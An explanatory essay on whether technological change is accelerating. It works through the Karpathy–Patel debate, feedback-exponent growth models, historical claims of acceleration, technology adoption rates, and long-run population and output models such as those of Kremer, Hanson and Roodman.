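# Whether technological change is accelerating, and how layers of tools speed the building of new ones

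## Fast change, steady growth and accelerating growth

Technological change is the process by which people invent tools and methods, improve them and spread them into general use. It has been fast for at least two centuries on almost any measure. Whether it is accelerating is a separate question. Those who think so usually point to a loop in which people use existing tools to make better ones, which then shorten the work on the next set. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the computer designer Danny Hillis both described such a loop well before today's AI systems existed.

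The October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* illustrates the disagreement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that compilers (programs that translate a programmer's text into processor instructions), error checkers and better languages had made programmers more productive without setting off explosive progress. He wondered whether AI was another such tool or would replace programmers entirely. His guest, Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee who later ran AI at Tesla, had trouble distinguishing AI from the earlier tools. He sees code editors, type checking, search engines and AI assistants as part of a continuous, decades-long process in which computing speeds up its own development.

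Karpathy had looked for that process in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and had not found it. Neither computers nor mobile phones visibly changed the rate of GDP growth. The first iPhone had no app store, later features arrived a few at a time, and people took years to adopt them, so the effect of each blended in with growth from other sources. He expects the same of AI, with growth staying at about 2% a year even as the world becomes very strange to live in.

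Patel replied that growth rates have jumped before. By his figures, the Industrial Revolution raised growth from about 0.2% a year to about 2%, and nobody looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would have found one invention responsible. He expected another jump from AI that can fully replace a person working at a computer, because such AI would itself be labour, as if the planet had gained ten billion people. He also said that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew 10% or more a year for decades. Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they took over information processing that people once did for a living. He was suspicious of the records from before the Industrial Revolution and thought a sudden jump unlikely, but said he could be convinced either way.

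Neither man's examples fully support his argument. Hong Kong and Shenzhen were catching up, as Patel acknowledged, and could copy methods that worked elsewhere. Their record is evidence that an economy can absorb such growth, but not that invention can produce it. Karpathy's computers took over some tasks and left people to do the rest, including most of the inventing, whereas Patel's argument is about what happens when the remaining tasks are automated too.

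### Speed, growth rate and doubling time

The speed of a technology or an economy is the amount it adds in a year. The growth rate is that amount as a percentage of what was already there. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. If the growth rate is constant, so is the doubling time, which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. At 0.2% a year, output doubles in about 350 years, at 2% in 35, and at 20% in just under four.

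Acceleration here means a rising growth rate, not just a larger increase each year. A savings account at a fixed 2% earns more money each year than the year before, but its growth rate stays the same. A physicist would call that acceleration too, which explains much of the confusion. When the growth rate keeps rising, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the growth is called super-exponential.

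Suppose two quantities both start at 1. One doubles every 10 years. The other takes 10 years to double the first time, 5 the second, 2.5 the third, and so on.

| Years from the start | Doubling every 10 years | Doubling times of 10, 5, 2.5 … years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 19.98 | 4.0 | about 1,000 |
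| 30 | 8 | no value |

The doubling times in the last column add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 years. No real quantity does this, because energy, materials or money run short first and the formula stops applying. The row for year 5 matters more in practice. On the smoothest curve with these doubling times, the accelerating quantity is slightly behind the steady one halfway through the first decade, so somebody picking the faster of the two at that point would have wrongly picked the steady one.

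Steady growth is easy to misread on an ordinary plot, because the curve lies nearly flat for most of its length and then turns sharply upward near the present. If the plot were redrawn to fit fifty years later, it would have the same shape, with today's steep part now flat and a new steep part at the right-hand edge. If a quantity doubles every 10 years, then *s* years before any chosen date it stood at 2^(−s/10) of its level on that date, which is half for ten years earlier and a thirty-second for fifty. The bend comes from the scale of the plot. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same series is a straight line.

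People in every age can therefore truthfully report unprecedented change even if growth is not accelerating. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, roughly one working life, and in that time gains as much as it had in its whole earlier history. If output grew at a constant 2%, an engineer retiring in 1900 and another retiring in 1990 could both truthfully say that it had risen more during their careers than in all the time before. Over two and a half centuries, the same steady rate multiplies output about 140 times.

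In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Karpathy of wanting both an intelligence explosion already under way and endless 2% growth. Most of that conflict is only apparent, since a steady exponential does become nearly vertical on an ordinary plot. But Karpathy did contradict himself when he agreed with Patel that AI would continue a "hyper-exponential" trend and said a little later that the growth rate would stay where it was. Mowshowitz's evidence for acceleration is a list of shrinking gaps between milestones, from billions of years for multicellular life to single years for recent AI. Shrinking gaps are shrinking doubling times only if each milestone multiplies some quantity by the same factor, and the list includes no such quantity.

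### The feedback exponent

How strongly does existing technology help to produce more of it? Economists put the question in one line:

dA/dt = c·A^φ

*A* is the level of the technology, such as how much computation a dollar buys, and the left-hand side is progress per year. The constant *c* is research input, held fixed at the same number of researchers with the same budget every year. The feedback exponent φ measures how strongly existing technology helps produce new technology. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from this model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and apply it to AI algorithms. They call acceleration self-sustaining when the growth rate rises with the level of technology while outside inputs stay the same.

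Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, c·A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology advances, so each doubling takes longer than the one before, although the yearly gain still grows if φ is above zero. If φ is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises, and the growth is super-exponential.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the previous one. At φ = 0.5 that is 1.41 times as long, and at φ = 2 it is half as long, as in the accelerating column of the table. At φ = 1.1 each doubling is only about 7% shorter than the last, and if the first takes 10 years, the formula does not reach infinity for about 150 years. Acceleration could therefore go almost unnoticed for a generation.

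Some feedback exists whenever φ is above zero, and almost every technology has it. Cunningham and colleagues remark that technologies contributing to their own improvement are as old as humanity. Karpathy's history of compilers and code editors is good evidence that φ is above zero, but it is not evidence about whether φ is above 1. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, counts both Karpathy and Patel among those who use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's capabilities to its successors. Others reserve the phrase for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, or for AI development that needs no people, so two people can agree that AI is improving itself and still expect very different futures.

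A growth curve alone reveals φ only if research input stays fixed. Suppose φ is 0.5 but research effort grows by 4% a year. If progress is proportional to effort, the technology's growth rate settles at 8% a year. This growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and anyone who ignored the increase in research effort would read it as φ = 1. Similarly, a laboratory that doubles its spending can bend its curve upward for a while with no change in feedback.

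Patel's argument about labour applies here. As long as researchers are human, the technology doesn't determine how many there are. If AI systems do the research, the technology produces its own research input. In the idealised case where effective research labour rises in proportion to *A*, the total exponent goes up by one, so a φ of 0.5, at which growth fades, gives a total of 1.5, at which growth accelerates. Nobody knows whether research labour would rise nearly that much. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive only if the feedback between research fields, together with the feedback from higher output to larger research budgets, outweighs the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity,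 meaning growth without limit in the equations, within six years. That figure is only as well founded as the assumptions behind it.

### Abstraction layers

Tools most clearly speed the building of new ones when they come as abstraction layers, which are finished sets of tools or parts that people can build on without handling what lies beneath. For example, the designer of an electric kettle needs to know the mains voltage and the shape of the plug, but can ignore the power station, transformers and cables. In computing, the standard example is the compiler, which Karpathy also uses. A programmer writes in a language such as C, and the compiler produces the machine-level instructions, so the programmer no longer thinks about them. Karpathy describes the history of programming as a slow climb through such layers, with people doing less and less of the low-level work.

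Even if each layer of tools speeds up work on the next, whether layers arrive faster and faster depends on how much work each new layer takes compared with the last. Suppose the first layer takes 10 years to build, and every finished layer doubles the speed at which people work. If each new layer takes the same amount of work as the last, the building times are 10, 5 and 2.5 years, so layers arrive faster and faster. If each takes twice as much work, because the easy layers came first, every layer takes 10 years. If each takes three times as much work, the building times are 10, 15 and 22.5 years, so layers arrive more and more slowly even though each one still doubles the builders' speed.

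Karpathy has since run a small loop himself. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he left an AI coding agent to experiment for two days on the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. It was tuning a much smaller model rather than itself, so this was not yet a system building its successor. Two months later he joined the AI company Anthropic to build a team that uses its Claude models to speed up research on pretraining, the long first phase of a model's training, according to *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026). None of this contradicts his view of growth. A gain of 11% raises the level once, and if every later round of equal length and effort also yields 11%, growth is steady. Growth would accelerate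 only if the gains themselves rose, for example from 11% to 13% and then 16%.

### Two claims and a test

The strongest argument for steady growth starts from the premise that tools have always helped to make tools, and that AI is the latest and perhaps the most useful of them. The growth rate still stays the same, on this argument, because each gain goes into harder problems and reaches the economy slowly. New layers of tools may even be what keeps growth at 2%. Patel restated Karpathy's view of the internet and AI this way, and Karpathy agreed. If this is right, it is unsurprising that computers made no visible change in the GDP curve, and we can infer little from that about what growth would have been without them.

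The strongest opposing argument is also consistent with most of the history. In this view, earlier layers of tools helped researchers but did not increase their number, which limited the pace of progress. A layer that does the research itself removes that limit, so the past two centuries of steady growth are a poor guide to what follows.

Growth could also be less dramatic than in either case. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI models to become central to their own development, but he also expects friction to offset the gains, with repetition and waste increasing as laboratories add more agents and computing power. He thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential, which would mean a φ well below 1.

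To tell these apart, we need a quantity measured the same way throughout and at least three successive doubling times. Suppose a measure of AI capability had been doubling every eight months and then doubled in four. That would be acceleration as defined here, but one shorter doubling time could equally reflect a single step to a new steady rate or a continuing fall in doubling times. Patel's industrial jump was a single step, since growth rose from 0.2% to 2% and then, by his own account, stayed there.

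Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why the source of the shortening cannot be inferred from the slope of a curve. He divides how much a small advance helps later research by how much it hardens the remaining problems. If this ratio is above 1, improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next; if it is below 1, they die away. (With constant terms and no delay between cycles, a ratio above 1 is equivalent to φ > 1, provided φ includes all the feedback.) In his basic model, extra staff and computing power speed up progress without changing the ratio. A well-funded field can therefore advance quickly with a ratio below 1, while progress can look ordinary in a field whose ratio has just passed 1. Evidence of a ratio above 1 would be a growth rate that keeps rising over several development cycles, after adjusting for growth in people, money and machines.

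Karpathy and Patel were also discussing different quantities for part of their argument. GDP covers every industry, and new methods reach most industries slowly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while broader, economically valuable abilities lag behind. Ten more years of 2% GDP growth would be strong evidence against an early economic jump, but fairly weak evidence about whether AI research had sped up.

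## How fast change has seemed and how fast technologies have spread

People reported that technological change was speeding up more than a century before today's AI systems. Most gave no figures that anyone could check, but the American historian Henry Adams did. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he measured progress by coal and estimated that the useful power drawn from the world's coal output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of the rise came from better engines, which by 1900 got three to four times as much power from each ton as engines had in 1840. Six doublings make a factor of 64, so by his figures the tonnage rose only about 16 to 21 times.

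A doubling time that stays at ten years for six decades is steady growth, at about 7% a year. To show acceleration in the sense used here, Adams needed evidence that doublings were slower in earlier times, but he had no data for those times. He suggested a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, for the eighteenth century, and added that the period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted", which assumes what he set out to show. His steamship example has the same weakness. He took the 30,000 horsepower of a liner in 1905, halved it once for each decade back to 1835, and got 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough for his purposes.

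Adams also wrote that, in his lifetime, the number of people pursuing new sources of power had grown from a few hundred at most to many thousands. This matters for the feedback exponent because an expanding research effort could have kept coal power doubling on schedule even if each discovery had made the next one harder.

### Witnesses after Adams

The architect Daniel Burnham told a town-planning conference in London in 1910 that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated" within fifty years, and that the next generations would achieve results that would stagger his own. By mid-century, the historian Arnold Toynbee was calling the acceleration of history a fact of observation and experience rather than an article of faith, but neither man specified a quantity that could be doubling.

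The mathematician John von Neumann is the person most often quoted on accelerating technological change, but the famous words are a paraphrase by his close friend Ulam. In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history. Ulam did not date the conversation or record von Neumann's reasons. Von Neumann's own *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) refers to "the accelerating industrial revolution", but its main argument is that industry had been able to expand safely because it always had more territory to expand into, and that this room ran out in the twentieth century.

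The American writer Alvin Toffler made the fullest case that change was accelerating in *Future Shock* (1970). He described a cycle in which an idea finds a practical use, the use spreads, and its spread prompts new ideas, and he claimed that every stage was getting shorter. Unlike most earlier observers, he also made a claim that later data could test. He wrote that the rich countries' output was doubling about every fifteen years, "and the doubling times are shrinking".

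Toffler's evidence for the shrinking was weak even then. He noted that French industrial production rose only 5% between 1910 and 1939 but about 220% between 1948 and 1965. But the first period included a world war and the Depression, and the second began while France was rebuilding. His energy figures, taken from the physicist Homi Bhabha, show consumption rising from one unit per century around 1850 to ten units per century about a hundred years later. That is a doubling about every thirty years, much slower than for Adams's coal power, although Bhabha counted all energy and Adams only the useful part of one fuel.

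Toffler had a better example in travel speed. By his account, the fastest vehicles reached 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938 and 800 about twenty years later, and by the 1960s astronauts were orbiting at 18,000. Those doubling times do shrink. But the series moves from locomotives, which carried the public, to aircraft and then to space capsules, which carried a handful of trained men. The economist John Kay, writing around 1999, looked at ordinary passengers instead. In 1939 they normally crossed the Atlantic by liner, and in 1969 they could cross it in six hours by jumbo jet. By 1999 the seats were more comfortable, but the journey was essentially the same.

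This testimony is good evidence of how change felt and which changes people noticed, but poor evidence of how fast change happened, because each witness has lived through only one period and knows the others second-hand. Toffler quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding as saying that almost as much had happened since his birth as in all the time before it, but anyone living through steady exponential growth could say the same. *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank founded by Robert Atkinson, adds that recent inventions look more numerous than old ones because novelty wears off. Few people now remember how exciting the audio cassette and the computer mouse were in the 1960s.

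The fact that people have long thought change in their own time was exceptional doesn't prove them wrong, though sceptics sometimes argue that it does. If growth had been accelerating for two hundred years, everyone who said so in that time would have been right.

### The case against acceleration

In *Ever accelerating hype*, the historian of technology David Edgerton (1997) checked claims like Toffler's against economic statistics. He cited the economist Angus Maddison's finding that the world economy grew considerably more slowly in 1973–92 than in 1950–73. He also cited figures from Gavyn Davies of Goldman Sachs showing that growth in the United States, Japan, the European Union and Britain fell in each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s. So the doubling times that Toffler saw shrinking in 1970 had already begun to lengthen when people were reading his book.

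Edgerton anticipated the objection that output totals conceal changes in what an economy produces. He answered that the fast-growing decades also brought upheaval. Between 1954 and 1966, France, Germany and Italy together lost more than five million farm jobs, and coal's share of the energy used by the six founding members of the Common Market fell from 75% in 1950 to 31% in 1967. He did not know whether such restructuring had since sped up or slowed down, but he saw no sign that it had been slower then.

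Edgerton's more lasting point is that people confuse the date of an invention with the date at which it changes anything. Electricity did most for American productivity between the world wars, decades after Thomas Edison built his first systems in the 1880s. In 1997, when commentators were writing about the internet, Edgerton suspected that the growing use of telephones and aeroplanes was doing more to connect the world. He concluded only that the case for acceleration "has not been proven", not that change had slowed.

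Kay reached a similar view from a 1967 Hudson Institute report, in which futurologists extended past trends in innovation to list what would almost certainly happen by 2000. They did well in electronics, where they expected fax machines, automated banking and perhaps even pocket telephones, though they missed the personal computer. Elsewhere they expected personal flying platforms, undersea colonies, human hibernation and programmed dreams. Kay concluded that one extraordinary industry had misled people about all the rest. Failed predictions are imprecise evidence about the pace of change, since a forecaster can misjudge where progress will occur as easily as how much there will be. But most of the Hudson Institute's misses overestimated progress, and its futurologists had assumed only that the historic pace would continue.

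Kay also addressed the most common defence of acceleration, which is that official statistics miss improvements in quality. He agreed that they probably do, but defenders would have to show that the statistics miss much more than they used to. A constant error in the growth rate lowers every year's figure by the same amount, so it cannot hide a rise.

ITIF returned to the subject in 2019 with *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, which makes the boldest claim of the group, that change is probably slower now than in some earlier periods. Its main example is the early twentieth century. The United States had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 22 million in 1926, and its electric utilities went from 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 to 69 billion in 1926. Vehicles therefore doubled about every two years and three months, and electricity doubled in a little under five years. These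 figures show that very rapid growth is not new, but both technologies were among the most successful of their time and started from almost nothing. Someone arguing the other side could pick present-day technologies that have grown just as fast. ITIF also had a stake in the answer, since it worried that belief in runaway change encourages people to oppose technology.

ITIF criticized Kurzweil's 2001 claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Steady growth of about 7% a year, which doubles the rate every ten years, is enough to produce that figure. If the first decade runs at twice the starting rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, the century adds up to 20,460 years' worth of progress. Kurzweil believes that the growth rate itself is rising, but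 this figure is not evidence for that.

At Davos in 2018, the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau said that the pace of change had never been so fast and would never be so slow again. The Oxford geographer Danny Dorling replied in *The Pace of Change* (2020) that earlier decades were faster on almost any definition. His grandparents' generation saw the first aeroplane, the nuclear bomb and the Moon landing, whereas the Boeing 747 was as old as he was. This is also testimony, this time against acceleration, and it depends just as much on which events the witness selects. Dorling also thought that AI was still largely pattern recognition and had been the next big thing at least four times in his life, a judgement that has held up poorly since 2020.

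A former editor of the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asserted in its pages that social change was running at hyper-speed and had overtaken technological change. Kavanagh and colleagues tested this impression in the same journal, using a wide range of indicators for the United States. They concluded that Americans in the new millennium were not living through especially rapid social change, at least compared with 1900–1950. They found little support for long, regular waves of change. The data better fitted a pattern of calm periods broken by bursts.

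That is the most systematic evidence against the popular view of social change, but it applies only indirectly to technology, because new tools can arrive quickly while families, schools and jobs change slowly. If change comes in bursts, a comparison of two periods also depends on how many bursts fall in each.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, take no side on the speed of change. They divide people in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and sceptics, and argue that the two camps differ more over history and philosophy than over technical facts. One question Fisher and Severini identify is whether technology will grow without limit, keep a steady pace or stagnate. They hold that science cannot prove the answers to such questions. That is fair for the distant future, and they show how easily each camp picks a curve and then fits history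 to it. But it is too strong for the past and the near future, where people can measure a growth rate and see whether it rises, as Toffler's claim about doubling times shows.

### How quickly inventions reach their users

Adoption figures seem to offer a way to settle these disputes, because they are based on counts of users rather than on impressions. Economists distinguish the adoption lag, which is the time between an invention and its first real use in a country, from depth of use, which is how much people do with the technology once they have it. A country with one telephone exchange and a country with a telephone in every kitchen have both adopted the telephone, but depth of use is much greater in the second.

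A chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* is the best-known illustration of faster adoption and has often been reprinted. It shows how many years each invention took to reach a quarter of the American population, falling from 46 for electricity to 7 for the World Wide Web. These figures depend heavily on the starting year chosen for each invention. The table keeps the year in which each invention reached a quarter of Americans and changes only the starting year.

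| Invention | Start date in the chart | Years to a quarter of Americans | Another possible start date | Years from that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1873 | 46 | 1882, New York's first central power station | 37 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 1878, first commercial exchange | 33 |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 | 1920, first regular broadcasts | 8 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 1941, first commercial broadcasts | 11 |
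| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | 1981, IBM's first model | 10 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 | 1973, first call from a handheld phone | 23 |
| World Wide Web | 1991 | 7 | 1969, first link in the internet's forerunner | 29 |

The chart dates radio and television from early experiments, decades before an American household could have tuned in to a regular service, but it dates the personal computer and the mobile phone from the first products on sale. If every technology is dated from when the public could first buy or use it, electricity and the telephone still took more than thirty years, but everything from radio onwards took between 7 and 16, with no clear trend. Radio took 8 years and the Web took 7.

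ITIF makes the same case with household figures. Radio went from 10% of American homes in 1925 to 68% a decade later, through the worst of the Depression, and television reached half of homes within eight years of going on sale. ITIF explains the telephone's slow start by the fact that most Americans were poor when it appeared and could not afford a new device, however good. Today even low-income families have some money to spare, so the same invention would spread faster now even if the pace of invention had not changed.

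The chart also includes only inventions that succeeded, a flaw that choosing different dates cannot fix. ITIF lists some products that were not close to being in half of American homes by 2019, including home robots, on sale since 2002, and consumer 3D printers, on sale since 2010. A fair test of whether adoption has sped up would follow every new product of each era, including the ones people have forgotten.

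The timing of a study can also make technologies seem to spread faster than they did. Toffler relied on work by Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute, who measured the time from an appliance's first sale to its peak production. The average was 34 years for appliances introduced before 1920 and eight years for those introduced between 1939 and 1959. But when Toffler published in 1970, the oldest appliance in the second group had been on sale for 31 years and the youngest for 11, so even a slow-spreading one could not yet have shown a span of 34 years. Some of the shortening may well have been real, since the later products could be sold to richer buyers with wired homes, but the study could not show how much.

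*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, provides better evidence. It traced 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with wide variation, and they adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. The problem with Young's appliances also applies here, though less severely, because recent inventions have had less time to show a long lag. Still, faster adoption fits many other changes over those two centuries, including cheaper transport and communication.

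In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries had narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they used each technology had widened. Compared with older technologies, newer ones reached poor countries sooner but were used less there relative to rich countries. Counting only first arrivals therefore shows convergence but misses the widening gap in use, which matters more for income.

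Faster adoption also differs from accelerating technology. The share of households using a technology cannot pass 100%, so every adoption curve eventually flattens, at a level that is hard to predict. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has spent decades fitting such curves, estimated in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72%. Fisher and Severini report that it now stands at about 92% in the United States and is still rising. Fast adoption helps tools speed the building of new ones only if the new users, or the money they spend, help produce the next technology.

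### Generative AI and the limits to diffusion

Generative AI, which writes text and code or makes images on request, has spread quickly by the simplest measure, the share of people who have used it. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and found that almost 40% had used it. Their survey a year later found that about 55% had. They measure each technology's spread from its first mass-market product, ChatGPT in 2022 and IBM's personal computer in 1981, which avoids the worst fault of Kurzweil's chart. By that count, overall use of generative AI grew faster than use of either the personal computer or the internet, while use at work grew about as fast as it had for the personal computer.

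The comparison favors AI in one respect, because a personal computer cost thousands of dollars in 1981, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. The abstraction layer helped on the user's side, since earlier industries had already put a screen and a connection into almost every home, and a new service needed only a web address.

AI still assisted with only a small share of work. From the 2024 survey, Bick and his co-authors estimated that share at between 0.5% and 3.5% of all American working hours. Use by firms also started low. In US Census Bureau surveys, 3.7% of businesses said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and 5.4% said so in February 2024. The share has since risen well above that. But such surveys count a firm as a user whether one employee drafts letters with AI or the whole company has reorganised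 around it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this gap central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the building of products, the first use of those products and their spread through the economy, and they argue that this spread is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Hospitals, banks and courts have to establish that a system is reliable in their own setting, regulators have to approve it, and staff have to change how they work. Like Edgerton, they cite the electrification of factories. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even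 if models improve every few months.

Patel's argument about AI as labour is one reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Factories had to be rebuilt because a motor does only part of the work. An AI system that could do a whole job at a computer would fit into a firm much as a new employee does, without the firm having to change its procedures. New companies could also start without the old procedures and take customers from those that kept them. The strength of this reply depends on how reliable the AI system is. A hospital will not hand over a job to a system that fails unpredictably, and it needs time to find out whether the system does.

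Another reply is that AI companies can adopt AI quickly even if hospitals and banks are slow to. AI companies write their own software and run their own experiments, and they can use a new model for both as soon as it is good enough, without having to persuade an outside regulator or retrain customers. AI could then speed up AI research more and more for years while most of the economy was still working out how to use older models.

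## Population, output and productivity over the long run

Economists have no adoption figures for early technologies such as the plough, so they need other measures to compare the present with the whole of history. For the distant past they use population, because a given area of land can feed more people only if somebody has found a better way to farm it. From about 1820 they have usable estimates of output for much of the world, and for more recent times they also have productivity, which is output per hour of work. A refined measure, total factor productivity, is the growth in output that remains after economists subtract what extra labour and equipment contributed.

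All these series can move without any change in technology. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century, but the survivors still knew how to build mills. Output rises when a country clears new farmland or when more of its people take paid jobs. A technology can also improve life but barely raise GDP. A free online map adds almost nothing to it, and a vaccine is counted at the price of the dose, however many children it saves. As Kay pointed out, such gaps in measurement can hide an acceleration only if they have grown.

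### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the best-known model of how population and technology drive each other. It starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use what anyone invents, then doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology. The growth rate of technology, *A*, is g·p, where *p* is population and *g* is inventiveness per person.

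The other half of the model comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less food than the one before. When technology improves, people eat better and more of their children survive, until the larger population brings income back down to subsistence. The level of technology therefore determines the size of the population. In a typical version, doubling the workforce on the same land raises output by about 60%, so a 10% improvement in technology eventually supports about 33% more people.

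Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself:

dp/dt = k·p²

The constant *k* combines inventiveness with the effect of limited land. This is the feedback equation with an exponent of 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The acceleration comes entirely from the growing number of inventors. If population stopped growing, technology in this simple version would advance at a constant rate, which corresponds to φ = 1.

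The economic historian DeLong (1998) lists the population estimates behind Kremer's work. The growth rates and doubling times in the table are calculated from these estimates.

| Period | World population at the start | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% | 2,500 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% | 570 years |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% | 1,560 years |
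| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% | 730 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% | 330 years |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.5% | 140 years |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.8% | 85 years |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.7% | 105 years |
| 1950–1998 | 2.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

The model fits the last thousand years well. The world's population was about seven times as large in 1900 as in 1000, and it grew about seven times as fast in 1900–1950 as in 1000–1500. The model fits earlier periods less well. The world had more than three times as many people in the first millennium AD as in 1000 BC, but its population grew only about a third as fast as in the preceding thousand years.

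Population and technology could also have risen together for some other reason, so Kremer looked for places that had developed separately. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas off from Asia, Australia from New Guinea, and Tasmania from Australia. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster on the larger land masses, which started with more people.

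By Kremer's figures, Europe, Asia and Africa combined had about 4.9 people per square kilometre in 1500, the Americas had 0.4 and Australia had 0.03. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania's population density may have been no lower than Australia's, but its people had a smaller range of tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the mainland, died out.

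The ordering matches the model's prediction, but it comes from only five places, and they differed in more than population. Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, and people reached the Americas late. The population figures are also uncertain. Kremer's estimate for the Americas is 14 million, while some later estimates are around 60 million. The higher figure would raise the density there to about 1.6 people per square kilometre, still well below that of the Old World. The ordering is reasonable evidence that population size helped technology advance, but weak evidence for the exact exponent.

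### One curve or several

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) described the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. He fitted two million years of world output with growth modes he called hunting, farming and industry. In one version of the fit, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming. The industrial mode doubles output about every six years, but world output was not yet growing that fast because the older mode still made up part of the total. Each mode multiplied output a few hundred times before the next one took over.

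In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) put the current doubling time of the world economy at 15 years and tentatively suggested from this pattern that a new mode might begin within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. Even a four-year doubling time means growth of about 19% a year. But the pattern contains only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, which are too few to establish a rule about when the next will come or how large it will be.

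Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, went back to a single accelerating curve. He wrote for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that wanted to know what the long record implied about the coming decades. Roodman let the effects of chance events accumulate, so if a plague halves output in his model, the next century starts from the lower level. The usual way to fit such a curve treats every departure from it as an error with no later consequences.

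Roodman ran the fitted equations forward many times from the present, and in half of the runs output became infinite by 2047. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, states this result more concretely, as a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. Standard extrapolations put growth at about 3% a year or less, so the rate would have to rise tenfold in less than two decades.

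Roodman took the 2047 result as a sign that the world economy has no natural tendency to settle at a steady growth rate, not as a prediction. When he added natural resources that production could use up, the model could also produce a collapse. He thought the real future would probably combine tendencies toward explosive growth and collapse.

Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than Roodman's model predicted from earlier data, and growth in recent decades has been slower than it predicted. Roodman wrote that earlier slowdowns had each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the Enlightenment. He added that this one might be different, but nobody can be sure.

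*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Ben Garfinkel, 2020) challenges the smooth curve, starting with the data. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson's series contains three population estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey. From then until modern times, it relies mainly on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures for early societies are often educated guesses. DeLong also warned that the close agreement among most estimates of ancient population did not make them correct. One source puts the world's population around 5000 BC at eight times the usual figure.

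The output figures for early times add almost no information beyond the population figures. Hanson explains that DeLong found that world population growth rose linearly with income per person between roughly 1850 and 1950, then used that relationship to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. A curve that fits both ancient population and ancient output therefore has little more support than one that fits ancient population alone.

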